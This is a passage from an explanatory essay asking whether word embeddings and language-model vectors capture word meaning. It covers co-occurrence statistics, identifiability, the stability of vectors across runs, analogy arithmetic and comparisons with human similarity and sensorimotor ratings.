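*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the months of the year. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so the formula predicts that their vectors form a loop in calendar order, and they do. At moderate numbers of dimensions, the loop remained even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months co-occurred, because many other words also vary with the seasons. A word's vector thus depends on its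 relations to the whole vocabulary, not just to the most closely related words.

This result also partly answers the earlier objection about weekdays. A single cosine cannot show that Tuesday follows Monday, but a whole set of vectors can contain the order of a cycle. The vectors still do not contain the cycle's direction, at least if co-occurrence depends only on the distance between months, because the distance between March and April is the same either way.

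### Same language, different vectors

The counts for "dog" and "bark" in the small corpus above are fixed, but the methods turn them into quite different targets.

| Training target | "Dog" and "bark" |
|---|---|
| word2vec, k = 1 | 1.39 |
| word2vec, k = 5 | −0.22 |
| word2vec, k = 15 | −1.32 |
| GloVe, if each bias equals the log of the word's count | −5.52 |
| The simplified model's M | 1.20 |

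The counts also depend on how they are collected, most clearly on the window size. Pennington and colleagues found that small windows worked better for grammatical analogies ("dance" is to "dancing" as "fly" is to "flying"), while large windows worked better for analogies about people and places ("Athens" is to "Greece" as "Berlin" is to "Germany"). They reason that grammar depends mostly on the nearest words, while information about a topic is spread more widely. Sahlgren's two lists of neighbours for "knife" showed a similar contrast, although his models differed in more than window size.

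Most programs give closer words in the window more weight. With a window of five, a neighbour three words away counts as 0.6 of a co-occurrence in word2vec and 0.33 in GloVe.

Very common words such as "the" provide little information, so word2vec randomly discards many of their occurrences, a step called subsampling. At the threshold that Levy and colleagues used, a word that makes up 1% of the corpus loses about 97% of its occurrences. The program does this before it applies the window, which brings the remaining words closer together. For example, dropping "to" from "the dog began to bark" brings "bark" within a two-word window of "dog". Goldberg and Levy suggest that this makes similarities more topical. In the 2013 paper, subsampling raised one model's accuracy on analogies between phrases from 27% to 42%.

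Embeddings depend on the content of the corpus as well as its size. GloVe scored 80.8% on the analogies about people and places after training on 1.6 billion words of Wikipedia, but 77.4% after training on six billion words of Wikipedia and news. Pennington and colleagues think Wikipedia worked well because it has thorough articles on most of the cities and countries in the test.

Levy and colleagues compared four methods while controlling for choices like these. No method was consistently best, and changing a single setting often made more difference than switching to a better algorithm or training on a larger corpus.

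### Contextual models

Large language models have a different objective. They work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most of them learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Training maximizes the sum, over the whole corpus, of

log P(token | all preceding tokens in the passage)

Word order now matters. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same pairs of words within a window, so word2vec treats them the same, but they require different predictions.

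Karkada and colleagues describe next-token prediction as the word-embedding task generalized from pairs of words to long sequences. With 10,000 words, a table of counts has 100 million cells for pairs and a trillion for three-word sequences. For longer sequences, nearly every cell is empty, so the model has to extrapolate to sequences that nobody has written. Its vectors therefore depend on both the corpus and how the network extrapolates.

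Pair counts still explain some of what these models learn. Karkada and colleagues (2026) also found the predicted loop of months inside a large language model. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified form of next-token prediction and finds that concepts emerge as the principal components, or main patterns, of training-data statistics. Neither result gives a formula for every vector in a full language model. Chatbot developers also train their models further, for example on people's ratings of answers, so the final vectors reflect more than the original text.

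A contextual model gives "bark" a different vector in each sentence, so a researcher who wants a single vector has to choose some sentences and average the vectors. If some of the sentences are about dogs and others are about trees, the average mixes the two senses again.

The researcher also has to choose a layer, since the vector for each occurrence changes from one layer to the next. The vectors that enter the first layer contain little or nothing about the surrounding words. The model uses the vectors that leave the last layer to predict the next token, so the vector at "bark" is suited to predicting what comes *after* "bark", which is a different task from describing bark. Researchers who choose different layers can therefore correctly report different nearest neighbours for the same word.

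A model may also split a rare word such as "banyan" into several tokens, each with its own vector, so researchers have to decide whether to average the vectors or use the last one. Most large language models process text only from left to right, so in "the bark of the old oak", the vector at "bark" cannot reflect "oak". The vector at "oak" can reflect both words, but it is not a vector for "bark".

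### What the vectors are a function of

A static embedding depends only on the counts of word pairs in a corpus and the settings of the training program, apart from the effects of a random starting point. For the simplified model, anyone with the counts and settings can calculate the vectors from the formula without training. Speakers' intentions and the properties of the things they described can affect the vectors only by affecting those counts. A contextual model's vectors depend on whole sequences of tokens, the design of the network, any further training, and the researcher's choice of occurrences and layer.

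The second step is therefore true, but it supports the argument less than it seemed to. Even if co-occurrence did give a word its meaning, a defender of the argument would have to specify which kind of co-occurrence: within two words or ten, with or without subsampling, compressed to 100 dimensions or 1,000.

Test scores don't identify one correct choice of algorithm and settings, because different choices do best on different tests. In Levy and Goldberg's comparison, compressed PMI tables did best on both tests of word similarity, while word2vec led on grammatical analogies, with 62.7% against 46.6% for the next-best method. Mikolov and colleagues themselves described the choice of algorithm and settings as specific to the task. Choosing by task is sensible for a tool, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the resulting vector is a word's one real meaning. If the meaning of "dog"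 were its vector, an engineer could change what "dog" means by widening the window, without any change in how people use the word.

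## Whether the data single out one latent meaning

The third step of the argument is that training on enough text averages out individual quirks and leaves one underlying meaning. This makes meaning a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helped produce the text. The step fails if many values of that quantity fit the text equally well, or if the value that fits best is not a meaning.

### When data can fix a hidden quantity

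A coin's chance of landing heads is a simple latent variable. We can't observe it directly, but if 70% of an endless run of tosses are heads, the chance must be 0.7. Statisticians call such a quantity identifiable.

Suppose a student's expected score on a test question is the student's ability times the easiness of the question. If Ann's ability is 4, Ben's is 2, and the question's easiness is 3, their expected scores are 12 and 6. Abilities of 8 and 4 with an easiness of 1.5 give the same scores. More testing could not distinguish the two versions, because both predict the same results on every test. The scores still show that Ann is twice as able as Ben, so the abilities are identifiable up to a common multiplier.

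*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if every successful training run gives the same representations, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if those representations also match the latent variables that generated the data. Training runs can therefore agree with one another without recovering those variables. The third step needs structural identifiability, and proving it requires assumptions about both the model and how the data arose.

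*Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 warning about a further risk, that investigators name a latent variable and then treat it as something real beyond the measurements. Everitt argued that if "verbal ability" is whatever certain tests have in common, the phrase is shorthand for correlations between the scores. He still thought latent variables were useful when they stand in for a theory the scientist has.

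### A random walk through topics

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) presents a theory of how text arises. In its model, every word has a latent vector v, and a "discourse vector" c represents what the text is about at a given moment.

1. The model emits a word w with probability proportional to exp(c · v(w)), which favours words whose vectors point roughly the same way as c.
2. The discourse vector then takes a small random step, and the model emits the next word.

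Because c moves slowly, two neighbouring words w and w′ come from almost the same c. The probability of getting both is then proportional to exp(c · v(w)) · exp(c · v(w′)), which equals exp(c · [v(w) + v(w′)]). Arora and colleagues average this over every direction in which c might point. If all directions are equally likely, the average depends only on the length of v(w) + v(w′). With d dimensions, the results are approximately

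log P(w) = |v(w)|² / 2d − log Z

log P(w,w′) = |v(w) + v(w′)|² / 2d − 2 log Z

Z is the total that turns the exponentials into probabilities. It could change with the topic, but it stays nearly constant if the word vectors are isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. Subtracting log P(w) and log P(w′) from the second line gives the PMI:

PMI(w,w′) = v(w) · v(w′) / d

Wider windows add a constant. This result is close to the target that Levy and Goldberg derived for word2vec, but their derivation needed a very large number of dimensions, while this one works with few. It also treats the vectors as part of the process that generated the text, so they exist independently of training. If text came from such a walk, PMI would determine every dot product between word vectors, and the dot products would determine the vectors up to a rotation or reflection.

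The model fits the data less well in one important place, the PMI formula. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the formula's error can be as large as the quantity it estimates, and they found larger errors there in practice. A more basic difficulty for the third step is that the model gives each word a single, fixed vector. The question is whether one meaning lies behind everybody's uses of a word, and the model already assumes something similar.

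### Words as lists of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different latent variable, a list of yes-or-no attributes for each word, such as royal or not and feminine or masculine. This representation draws on psychology experiments in which people describe words by their features. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes.

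Suppose there are just two attributes. Words that match in royalty co-occur 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, and words that differ in it 0.5 times as often. For gender, the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" match in royalty and differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The ratios for two context words are:

| Context | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
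| king | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| queen | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In the first row, "king" has 1.5 times the value of "queen", and "man" has 1.5 times the value of "woman". In the second row, both ratios are two-thirds. The differences are unequal (0.6 and 0.2 in the first row), but taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences. In every context, the log for "king" minus the log for "man" plus the log for "woman" equals the log for "queen".

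The general proof is short. Write each attribute as +1 or −1, and let a and b be the values of one attribute for two words. There are only three cases to cover (both +1, both −1, or one of each), so three constants are enough to write the log of that attribute's factor as

δ + η(a + b) + γab

When the second word is fixed, b is a constant, so the expression is a constant plus a multiple of a. The log of the whole ratio is the sum of these expressions over all attributes, so it is affine in the first word's attributes, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of them. The attributes of "king" minus those of "man" plus those of "woman" are the attributes of "queen", and an affine function preserves that relation. Vectors built from the log table therefore satisfy king − man + woman = queen exactly, given enough dimensions. Eight attributes allow 256 different words, but the log table for all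 256 contains at most nine independent patterns, so nine dimensions are enough.

Real vocabularies lack a word for most combinations of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the analogies still emerged when the researchers kept only 15% of the possible words and added random noise to the co-occurrences.

Korchinski and colleagues reject the random-walk model's evenly spread space for two reasons. If the space had no preferred directions, the main patterns in the PMI table would be equally strong, but in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely. The strongest patterns also correspond to the relations that appear in analogies, which we would have no reason to expect if the space were evenly spread. Arora and colleagues did find that their trained vectors were fairly evenly dispersed, but that does not explain the unequal patterns in the table.

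Data can therefore count against a proposed latent variable, even one that explains PMI and analogies. They provide less support for its replacement. The table contains a pattern that separates "king" from "man", but the label "royalty" comes from the researcher. If two attributes had equally strong effects, the patterns alone would not even separate them, because any two blends of the attributes would describe the table just as well.

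### The time of year

The best evidence that embeddings recover something latent comes from Karkada and colleagues (2026), who found that the embeddings of the months form a loop, and that the loop remained when they deleted every sentence in which two months appear together. They attribute both results to a latent variable, the time of year.

When co-occurrence depends only on the interval between two months, the patterns in the table are sine and cosine waves. The strongest two rise and fall once a year, and they place month number m at

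(cos 30m°, sin 30m°)

apart from a scale factor. That gives twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart. Weaker patterns complete two or more cycles a year and add ripples to the circle.

To explain why the circle survives the deletions, Karkada and colleagues assign every seasonal word a peak time of year. "Ski" peaks in winter and "beach" in summer, and the PMI of any two seasonal words depends on the gap between their peaks, so the calendar affects many cells of the table. A vocabulary of 25,000 words gives a table of 625 million cells, only 144 of which are for pairs of months. The seasonal pattern gets stronger as the number of seasonal words grows, so deleting a fixed number of cells barely disturbs it. In a further test, adding a handful of highly seasonal words to the months was enough to restore the months' order, but adding the words "one" to "seventeen" was not.

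This is impressive because the time of year is a real feature of the world that influences what people write, and the program recovers the order of the months without the most direct evidence for it. But it recovers only an arrangement. The circle shows which months are neighbours and how far apart they are, but not that a month is a stretch of time. The same study found that historical years lie along an open curve and that the vectors for American states roughly reproduce a map. In each case the structure belongs to a whole group of words, and a single word has a position only relative to the others.

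The calendar is also an easy case for the third step, because nearly all writers of English agree on the order of the months. They agree less on when to ski, because New Zealand and Canada have winter at opposite times of year. If half a corpus came from each country, one half would pull "ski" toward July and the other toward January. Those months are opposite points on the circle and average to its centre, so "ski" would seem to have no season, even though both groups of speakers associate it with one.

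### The same predictions from different vectors

Ann and Ben's test scores have a close parallel in word embeddings, where the training target depends only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors. For example, the word vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, and their dot products with the context vector (2, 3) are 2 and 5. Stretching the second axis tenfold for words and shrinking it tenfold for contexts changes the word vectors to (1, 0) and (1, 10) and the context vector to (2, 0.3). The dot products are still 2 and 5, but the cosine between the two words drops to 0.10. Stretching the first axis instead gives (10, 0) and (10, 1), with a cosine of 0.995.

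Stretching is one of many ways to change the vectors without changing any prediction. In general, one can multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) counts K × K degrees of freedom for vectors of K numbers, or 90,000 for the usual 300. Fixing K of the context vectors in advance removes this freedom and makes separate runs comparable, but the choice of values is a convention.

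Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, calculate how much of this freedom affects cosines. Rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale do not change cosines. For 300-dimensional vectors, that leaves 45,149 degrees of freedom that change cosines without changing the model's predictions.

They also measured the effect on two sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Stretching the axes of word2vec vectors by well-chosen amounts raised their correlation with the ratings from 0.70 to 0.80 on WordSim-353 and from 0.44 to 0.58 on SimLex-999. These gains overstate what anyone could achieve in practice, because the researchers tuned 300 numbers on the same few hundred pairs they used for scoring. They warn that a real application would need separate test data. Still, nothing in the training objective favors the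 original vectors over the stretched ones.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found the same problem in recommendation systems, which learn vectors for users and for items such as films. They compared two forms of regularization, which penalizes large numbers to discourage a model from fitting noise. In one form, the penalty applies only to the product of the two tables of vectors, so stretching an axis does not increase it and the cosines are arbitrary. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one such stretch gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero.

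Penalizing each table separately solves this. Suppose two numbers x and y must multiply to 1, and the penalty is x² + y². The pair (1, 1) has a penalty of 2, while (10, 0.1) has a penalty of just over 100, so training favors the balanced pair. Steck and colleagues show that this form of training leaves only rotations, which preserve cosines. Carrington and colleagues point out that if the data table is symmetric, as a table of word-word counts can be, one can instead require each word to have the same vector as a word and as a context. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) adds a third solution, keeping every vector at length 1 during training so that the dot product equals the cosine. The paper accepts that the warning applies to models trained on ordinary dot products, which include word2vec and GloVe.

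The reply largely works as a defence of using cosines in practice. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, treat two embeddings that differ by a rotation as essentially identical, which is reasonable for any use that depends on cosines. When Carrington and colleagues stretched GloVe vectors at random 1,000 times, the original vectors scored toward the top of the range, so ordinary training does not arrive at a solution at random.

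But the modeller imposes balance on the data. In factorization methods such as LSA, an exponent sets how much the strong patterns count. If two patterns have strengths of 100 and 1, an exponent of 0.5 scales their axes by 10 and 1, while an exponent of 0 gives them equal weight. Every exponent is compatible with the same approximation of the table, and Yin and Shen cite studies in which different exponents suited different tasks. Carrington and colleagues tried a constraint that leaves only rotations undetermined. It raised GloVe's score on WordSim-353 from 0.60 to 0.64 but lowered word2vec's from 0.70 to 0.65. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best similarities.

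### New seeds and resampled documents

Training usually starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". Yin (2018), in *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings*, trained word2vec twice on the same text with the same settings, using single characters in place of words. Plots of the two sets of vectors looked different at first, but one was roughly a rotation of the other.

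Word embeddings often differ by more than a rotation, because their nearest neighbours differ and a rotation cannot change those. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) measured stability as the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings share, as *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) explains. They found substantial instability, and stability varied enormously among words of medium frequency. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) reviews several studies in which a new random start changed the nearest neighbours even with the same corpus and settings.

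Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, varied the documents instead. They had in mind researchers who use embeddings to study a particular body of text, and who might compare the associations of "marijuana" in federal court opinions, newspaper sports pages and a Reddit science forum. For several algorithms, small changes to the training documents had a large effect on nearest neighbours, and including or leaving out particular documents could make a substantial difference. The effect was greater in smaller corpora. They recommend averaging over many resampled versions of the corpus rather than relying on a single embedding. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports surprisingly large variation between runs of word2vec, GloVe and fastText, and also proposes averaging over runs.

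Yin and Shen's analysis may explain why the months are so stable when the neighbours of an ordinary word are not. They treat the observed table as a clean table plus noise, and show that noise does most damage to weaker patterns and to those with nearly equal strengths. The seasonal pattern is strong because many words contribute to it, but a word's exact list of neighbours can depend on small differences between cosines, which noise can easily change.

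Yin and Shen also define an "oracle embedding", the vectors that a procedure would produce from the clean table. This is probably the most precise version of the "true" embedding that the third step needs, and averaging over runs and samples is a sensible way to approximate it. However, each choice of table, exponent and number of dimensions has its own oracle. The clean table also describes unlimited text from the same mixture of writers, so it preserves any differences between them.

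### Several senses in one vector

One kind of difference remains even with a perfect estimate. Arora and colleagues extended their random-walk model to ambiguous words in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016). They proved that, in the extended model, the same linear transformation turns the average of any word's context vectors into that word's own vector.

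This explains what happens to "bark". Suppose that 70% of its occurrences concern dogs and 30% concern trees. Its average context is then 0.7 times the average dog context plus 0.3 times the average tree context. A linear transformation preserves such sums, so

v(bark) = 0.7 · v(dog sense) + 0.3 · v(tree sense)

In a corpus of forestry manuals, the weights might be 0.05 and 0.95. The vector would be very different, although neither sense had changed and no writer had made a mistake. So a word's vector may change because people write about different things, even if they still mean the same things by the word.

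The senses survive averaging, but the resulting vector does not determine what they are, just as 10 could be the sum of 7 and 3 or of 6 and 4. To separate them, a researcher has to add an assumption, such as that all words draw on a limited stock of sense directions and each word uses only a few. The problem for the third step is that training estimates a mixture of senses for "bark", and no English speaker uses the word to mean 70% of one thing and 30% of another.

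### Identifiability in language models

Language models avoid this mixture by giving each occurrence of a word its own vector, but the vectors can still be transformed without changing the model's predictions. At its last layer, a model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and every possible next token y has an output vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so if we multiply every f(x) by the matrix A and every g(y) by its inverse transpose, the two again cancel.

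*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates an earlier theorem that if two models make exactly the same predictions and their vectors use every dimension of the space, an invertible linear transformation must relate one model's vectors to the other's. Such a transformation can change the cosines between vectors. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that the training objective does not fix the geometry of a language model's space, although gradient descent, the usual training method, often produces a space in which cosines are informative.

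Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that models can make nearly the same predictions yet have very different internal representations. For example, two image classifiers might both give the right label a probability close to 1, while one places its dog pictures next to its cats and the other places them next to its trucks. This affects only the tiny probabilities they give to wrong labels, which barely change the usual measure of difference between predictions. As both classifiers become more confident, that difference shrinks toward zero, but the two arrangements stay as unlike as before. The researchers found something similar in classifiers trained on a standard set of small photographs. The proof shows that good predictions alone cannot guarantee a particular arrangement, but it doesn't show that language models will disagree this badly,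 because next words are usually less certain than photo labels. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The best linear transformation from one to the other left an average mismatch of 13% of the width of the space. The best rotation with a change of scale left 15%, and only reordering the axes left 22%. The runs had learned related but not identical structures. This is evidence of statistical identifiability, but it does little to show whether either run matches the source of the text.

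Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, address the source directly. They assume that hidden concepts, each with a limited number of values, generate both the text so far and the next token. With some further conditions, they prove that a language model's vector is approximately

f(x) = A · [log P(concepts | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log probability of each combination of concept values, given the text. This result connects next-word prediction to the causes of the text. Liu and colleagues report consistent results from Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models.

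It also assumes that such concepts produced the text, without specifying which ones. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, far more than the few thousand numbers in a typical vector, so in general nobody could recover the whole list from the vector. The approximation is good only when the text nearly determines the concepts. Liu and colleagues mention that a speaker's intent and tone may shape a sentence without showing in it.

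### Latents that different agents share

The theorems above compare one network with another or with an assumed source. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) covers a case closer to the dispute between a speaker and a model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

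Both agents' latents must satisfy *mediation*, which means X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once the latent is known. Alice's latent must also satisfy *redundancy*, which means either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties *natural*.

In one of their examples, a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times and the rolls are split into two batches of 500. Either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent.

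The proof that Bob's latent must determine Alice's is intuitive. Bob's latent mediates between the batches, so everything they have in common passes through it. Alice's latent can be read off either batch, so it is one of the things they have in common. The converse also holds. Bob could use either batch as his latent, so Alice can be sure that his latent determines hers only if each batch does. Both results still hold if there are small errors in the conditions.

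This improves on the third step because it gives a condition for a shared latent instead of presuming that one exists. For example, given two large batches of text that contain "bark", the general pattern of the word's use is a natural latent if either batch is enough to work it out and if knowing it makes one batch uninformative about the other. Any agent who predicts the text equally well and whose latent accounts for everything the batches share must then have that pattern in some form.

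Wentworth and Lorell stress that natural latents do not always exist. If one batch of occurrences of "bark" comes from dog owners and the other from foresters, neither is enough to work out how the other group uses the word, so redundancy fails. If a word is rare, either half of the data has too few occurrences to show much about how the word is used. The theorem also requires the agents to agree in their predictions from the start. A forester and a dog owner who expect different sentences around "bark" do not meet that requirement, so the theorem does not guarantee that either one's latent is a function of the other's.

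## What agreement with human judgments shows

Proofs about training can show that a pattern in the vectors is stable, but not that it is related to meaning. To test that, researchers compare the vectors, or the answers of models built on them, with people's judgments about the same words. The fourth step of the argument needs such an outside check before anyone calls an embedding the word's real meaning, and embeddings pass many of these checks, some impressively.

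### Similar words and related words

In the most common test, people rate pairs of words for similarity. Researchers then rank the pairs twice, once by average rating and once by cosine, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Felix Hill, Roi Reichart and Anna Korhonen published SimLex-999, a set of 999 rated word pairs, in 2015 because older sets did not separate similarity from relatedness. A coast and a shore are similar because they are nearly the same thing, while clothes and a closet are only related. In the older WordSim-353, "clothes" and "closet" score 8.0 out of 10, not far below "coast" and "shore" at 9.1. Hill and colleagues told their raters to ignore association, and "clothes" and "closet" fell to 1.96 while "coast" and "shore" stayed at 9.0. Static embeddings tend to do worse on SimLex-999 because related words, such as "clothes" and "closet", appear in the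 same passages even when they are not similar.

Raters also disagree with one another, which limits the score a model can reach. On SimLex-999, two people's ratings correlate at about 0.67 on average. The limit depends on whether the model has to predict one person's ratings or the average of many, although researchers often quote 0.67 as the ceiling. Suppose each rating is a shared judgment plus random noise. A perfect model of the shared judgment would correlate with one person's ratings at √0.67, or about 0.82, and with the average of dozens of people's ratings at nearly 1, because averaging cancels most of the noise. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between a typical rater and the average of the other raters, which is about 0.78.

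Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached that level with LLaMA3-70B, an open language model from 2024. They showed the model a series of definitions paired with words, then gave it a new definition, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the vector from which it predicted the missing word. The cosines between these vectors correlated with the SimLex ratings at 0.776, against 0.464 for FastText, a static embedding. The comparison somewhat favours LLaMA, because a definition picks out one sense of a word and FastText had no definitions. Even so, low scores on SimLex-999 are no longer a good objection to the idea that meanings can be learned from text.

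### Reading off one feature

Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are, and a single cosine cannot express both facts. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings* (2022), Gabriel Grand and colleagues tested whether static vectors contain such features separately, for example by using the vectors to order animals by size.

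1. They took the vectors for a few words meaning "small" and a few meaning "large".
2. They subtracted the small words' vectors from the large words' vectors and averaged the differences. The result, d, points from "small" to "large".
3. For each animal's vector v, they calculated v · d / |d|, which is the animal's position along that line.

With made-up vectors of two numbers, let "small" be (1, 2) and "large" be (4, 6). Then d, the difference between them, is (3, 4), and its length is 5. If "mouse" is (2, 1), its position along d is (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. If "dog" is (3, 4) and "elephant" is (5, 5), their positions are 5 and 7, so the three animals are in the correct order of size.

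Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, and the words' positions matched people's ratings in many but not all of them. The procedure uses no ratings, so the matches cannot result from fitting the vectors to people's answers. The matches also show that vectors can contain information that is not visible in the cosine between two words. However, the researcher has to know which feature to look for and which words mark its two ends.

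Colour is a harder case because it seems to be something one has to see. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues took the vectors for colour words from models trained on text and compared them with a standard chart of colour chips. They placed the chips in a space where distance roughly matches how different two colours look. The arrangement of the vectors matched that of the chips well beyond chance, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Part of that difference came from the way writers combine colour terms with other words.

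The models' only input was text, but sighted people wrote most of it, and they use "orange" more like "red" than like "blue". This result is about how colours relate to one another. A model can place yellow between orange and green without linking it to bananas, so the result is compatible with Baroni and Lenci's finding that older models had trouble with the typical colours of things.

### "King" minus "man" plus "woman"

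With ordinary word2vec vectors, "king" − "man" + "woman" usually gives "king", although the most famous evidence that vectors capture meaning is the claim that it gives "queen".

Suppose that all the vectors have length 1 and that the cosine of "man" and "woman" is 0.77, about the value word2vec produces.

| | man | woman | queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| queen | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1 |

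For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the dot product, so we can work out how close the result is to each word:

- Dot product with "king": 1 − 0.23 + 0.13 = 0.90
- Dot product with "queen": 0.65 − 0.17 + 0.32 = 0.80

The result has a length of about 1.12, and dividing by that length gives cosines of 0.80 for "king" and 0.71 for "queen". "Man" and "woman" have similar vectors, so subtracting the first and adding the second leaves the point fairly close to "king". The standard procedure returns "queen" only because it excludes the three input words as answers.

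In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016), Tal Linzen explained that once the input words are excluded as answers, the best remaining answer may be the nearest neighbour of the third word. For "car is to cars as apple is to what?", a program could ignore the first two words, look up the nearest neighbour of "apple", and answer "apples". In 2017, Anna Rogers and colleagues found that success depends heavily on how close the right answer is to the input words. Malvina Nissim and colleagues showed in 2020 that excluding the input words had also distorted claims about bias, because a program that completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" cannot answer "doctor", however closely its vector matches.

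Even after the correction, the arithmetic in the example moved in a useful direction, raising the cosine with "queen" from 0.65 to 0.71. For some relations, especially grammatical ones such as singular and plural, the differences between paired words are fairly consistent, and the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues explains why. Researchers can also still use analogy scores to compare embeddings, provided that the same exclusions apply to all of them. Linzen proposes reporting how much better the full arithmetic does than a method that ignores the first two words. But the idea that the sum gives the meaning of "queen" has to be abandoned.

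### Smell, touch and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for the limits of what models learn from text. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words, using the same questions that people had answered for two large collections of ratings. For one collection, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body.

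They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The last column gives the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Type of feature | Features | Model matched human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | 5 | 2 of 20 |

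GPT-4 accounted for all six successes in the bottom two rows. Its ratings of pleasantness correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93, and its ratings of hand and arm movement at 0.66.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for the features most closely tied to sight. How closely a feature was tied to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to separate the effects of image training from those of the other differences.

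The ratings from the two GPT models date from mid-2023, so they describe an earlier generation, although Xu and colleagues report that the newer DeepSeek-V3 performed much like GPT-4. The original instructions for the sensory and motor ratings produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers instead asked how much *human beings* experience each thing. The answers are therefore predictions about people.

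Further training can quickly improve predictions of this kind. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on others. They compared the words' positions relative to one another in the model's ratings and in people's, and found that training raised the correlation from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.577, but training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped little. Before the extra training, the model's visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's even though GPT-4o-mini accepts images, so learning from images does not guarantee humanlike visual ratings.

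### Millions of odd ones out

Ratings confine people to features a researcher has chosen. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others, for any reason. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, took 4.7 million of people's choices about 1,854 objects and had GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 choose from the same triplets. The 4.7 million choices cover only 0.44% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

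To fill in the rest, they gave each object a list of 66 numbers, none of them negative, and fitted the numbers to the choices. The similarity s of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j, and so rejects k, is

e^s(i,j) / [e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k)]

Du and colleagues did this separately for people and for each model, then looked at which objects scored highly on each of the 66 dimensions. All three sets had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but only the human set had separate dimensions for white, red and black and for shapes such as tubes and spheres. The models had narrower categories, such as vegetables and headwear. The colours may be missing partly because GPT-3.5 was given written descriptions, while people saw pictures. But Gemini was also given pictures, and colour was still less prominent in its choices.

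Each source's set of 66 numbers predicted its choices better than guessing, which would get 33.3%. The sets predicted 64.1% of people's choices, 63.4% of Gemini's and 56.7% of GPT-3.5's. These figures measure how well each set predicts new choices from the same source, not how often people and models agree.

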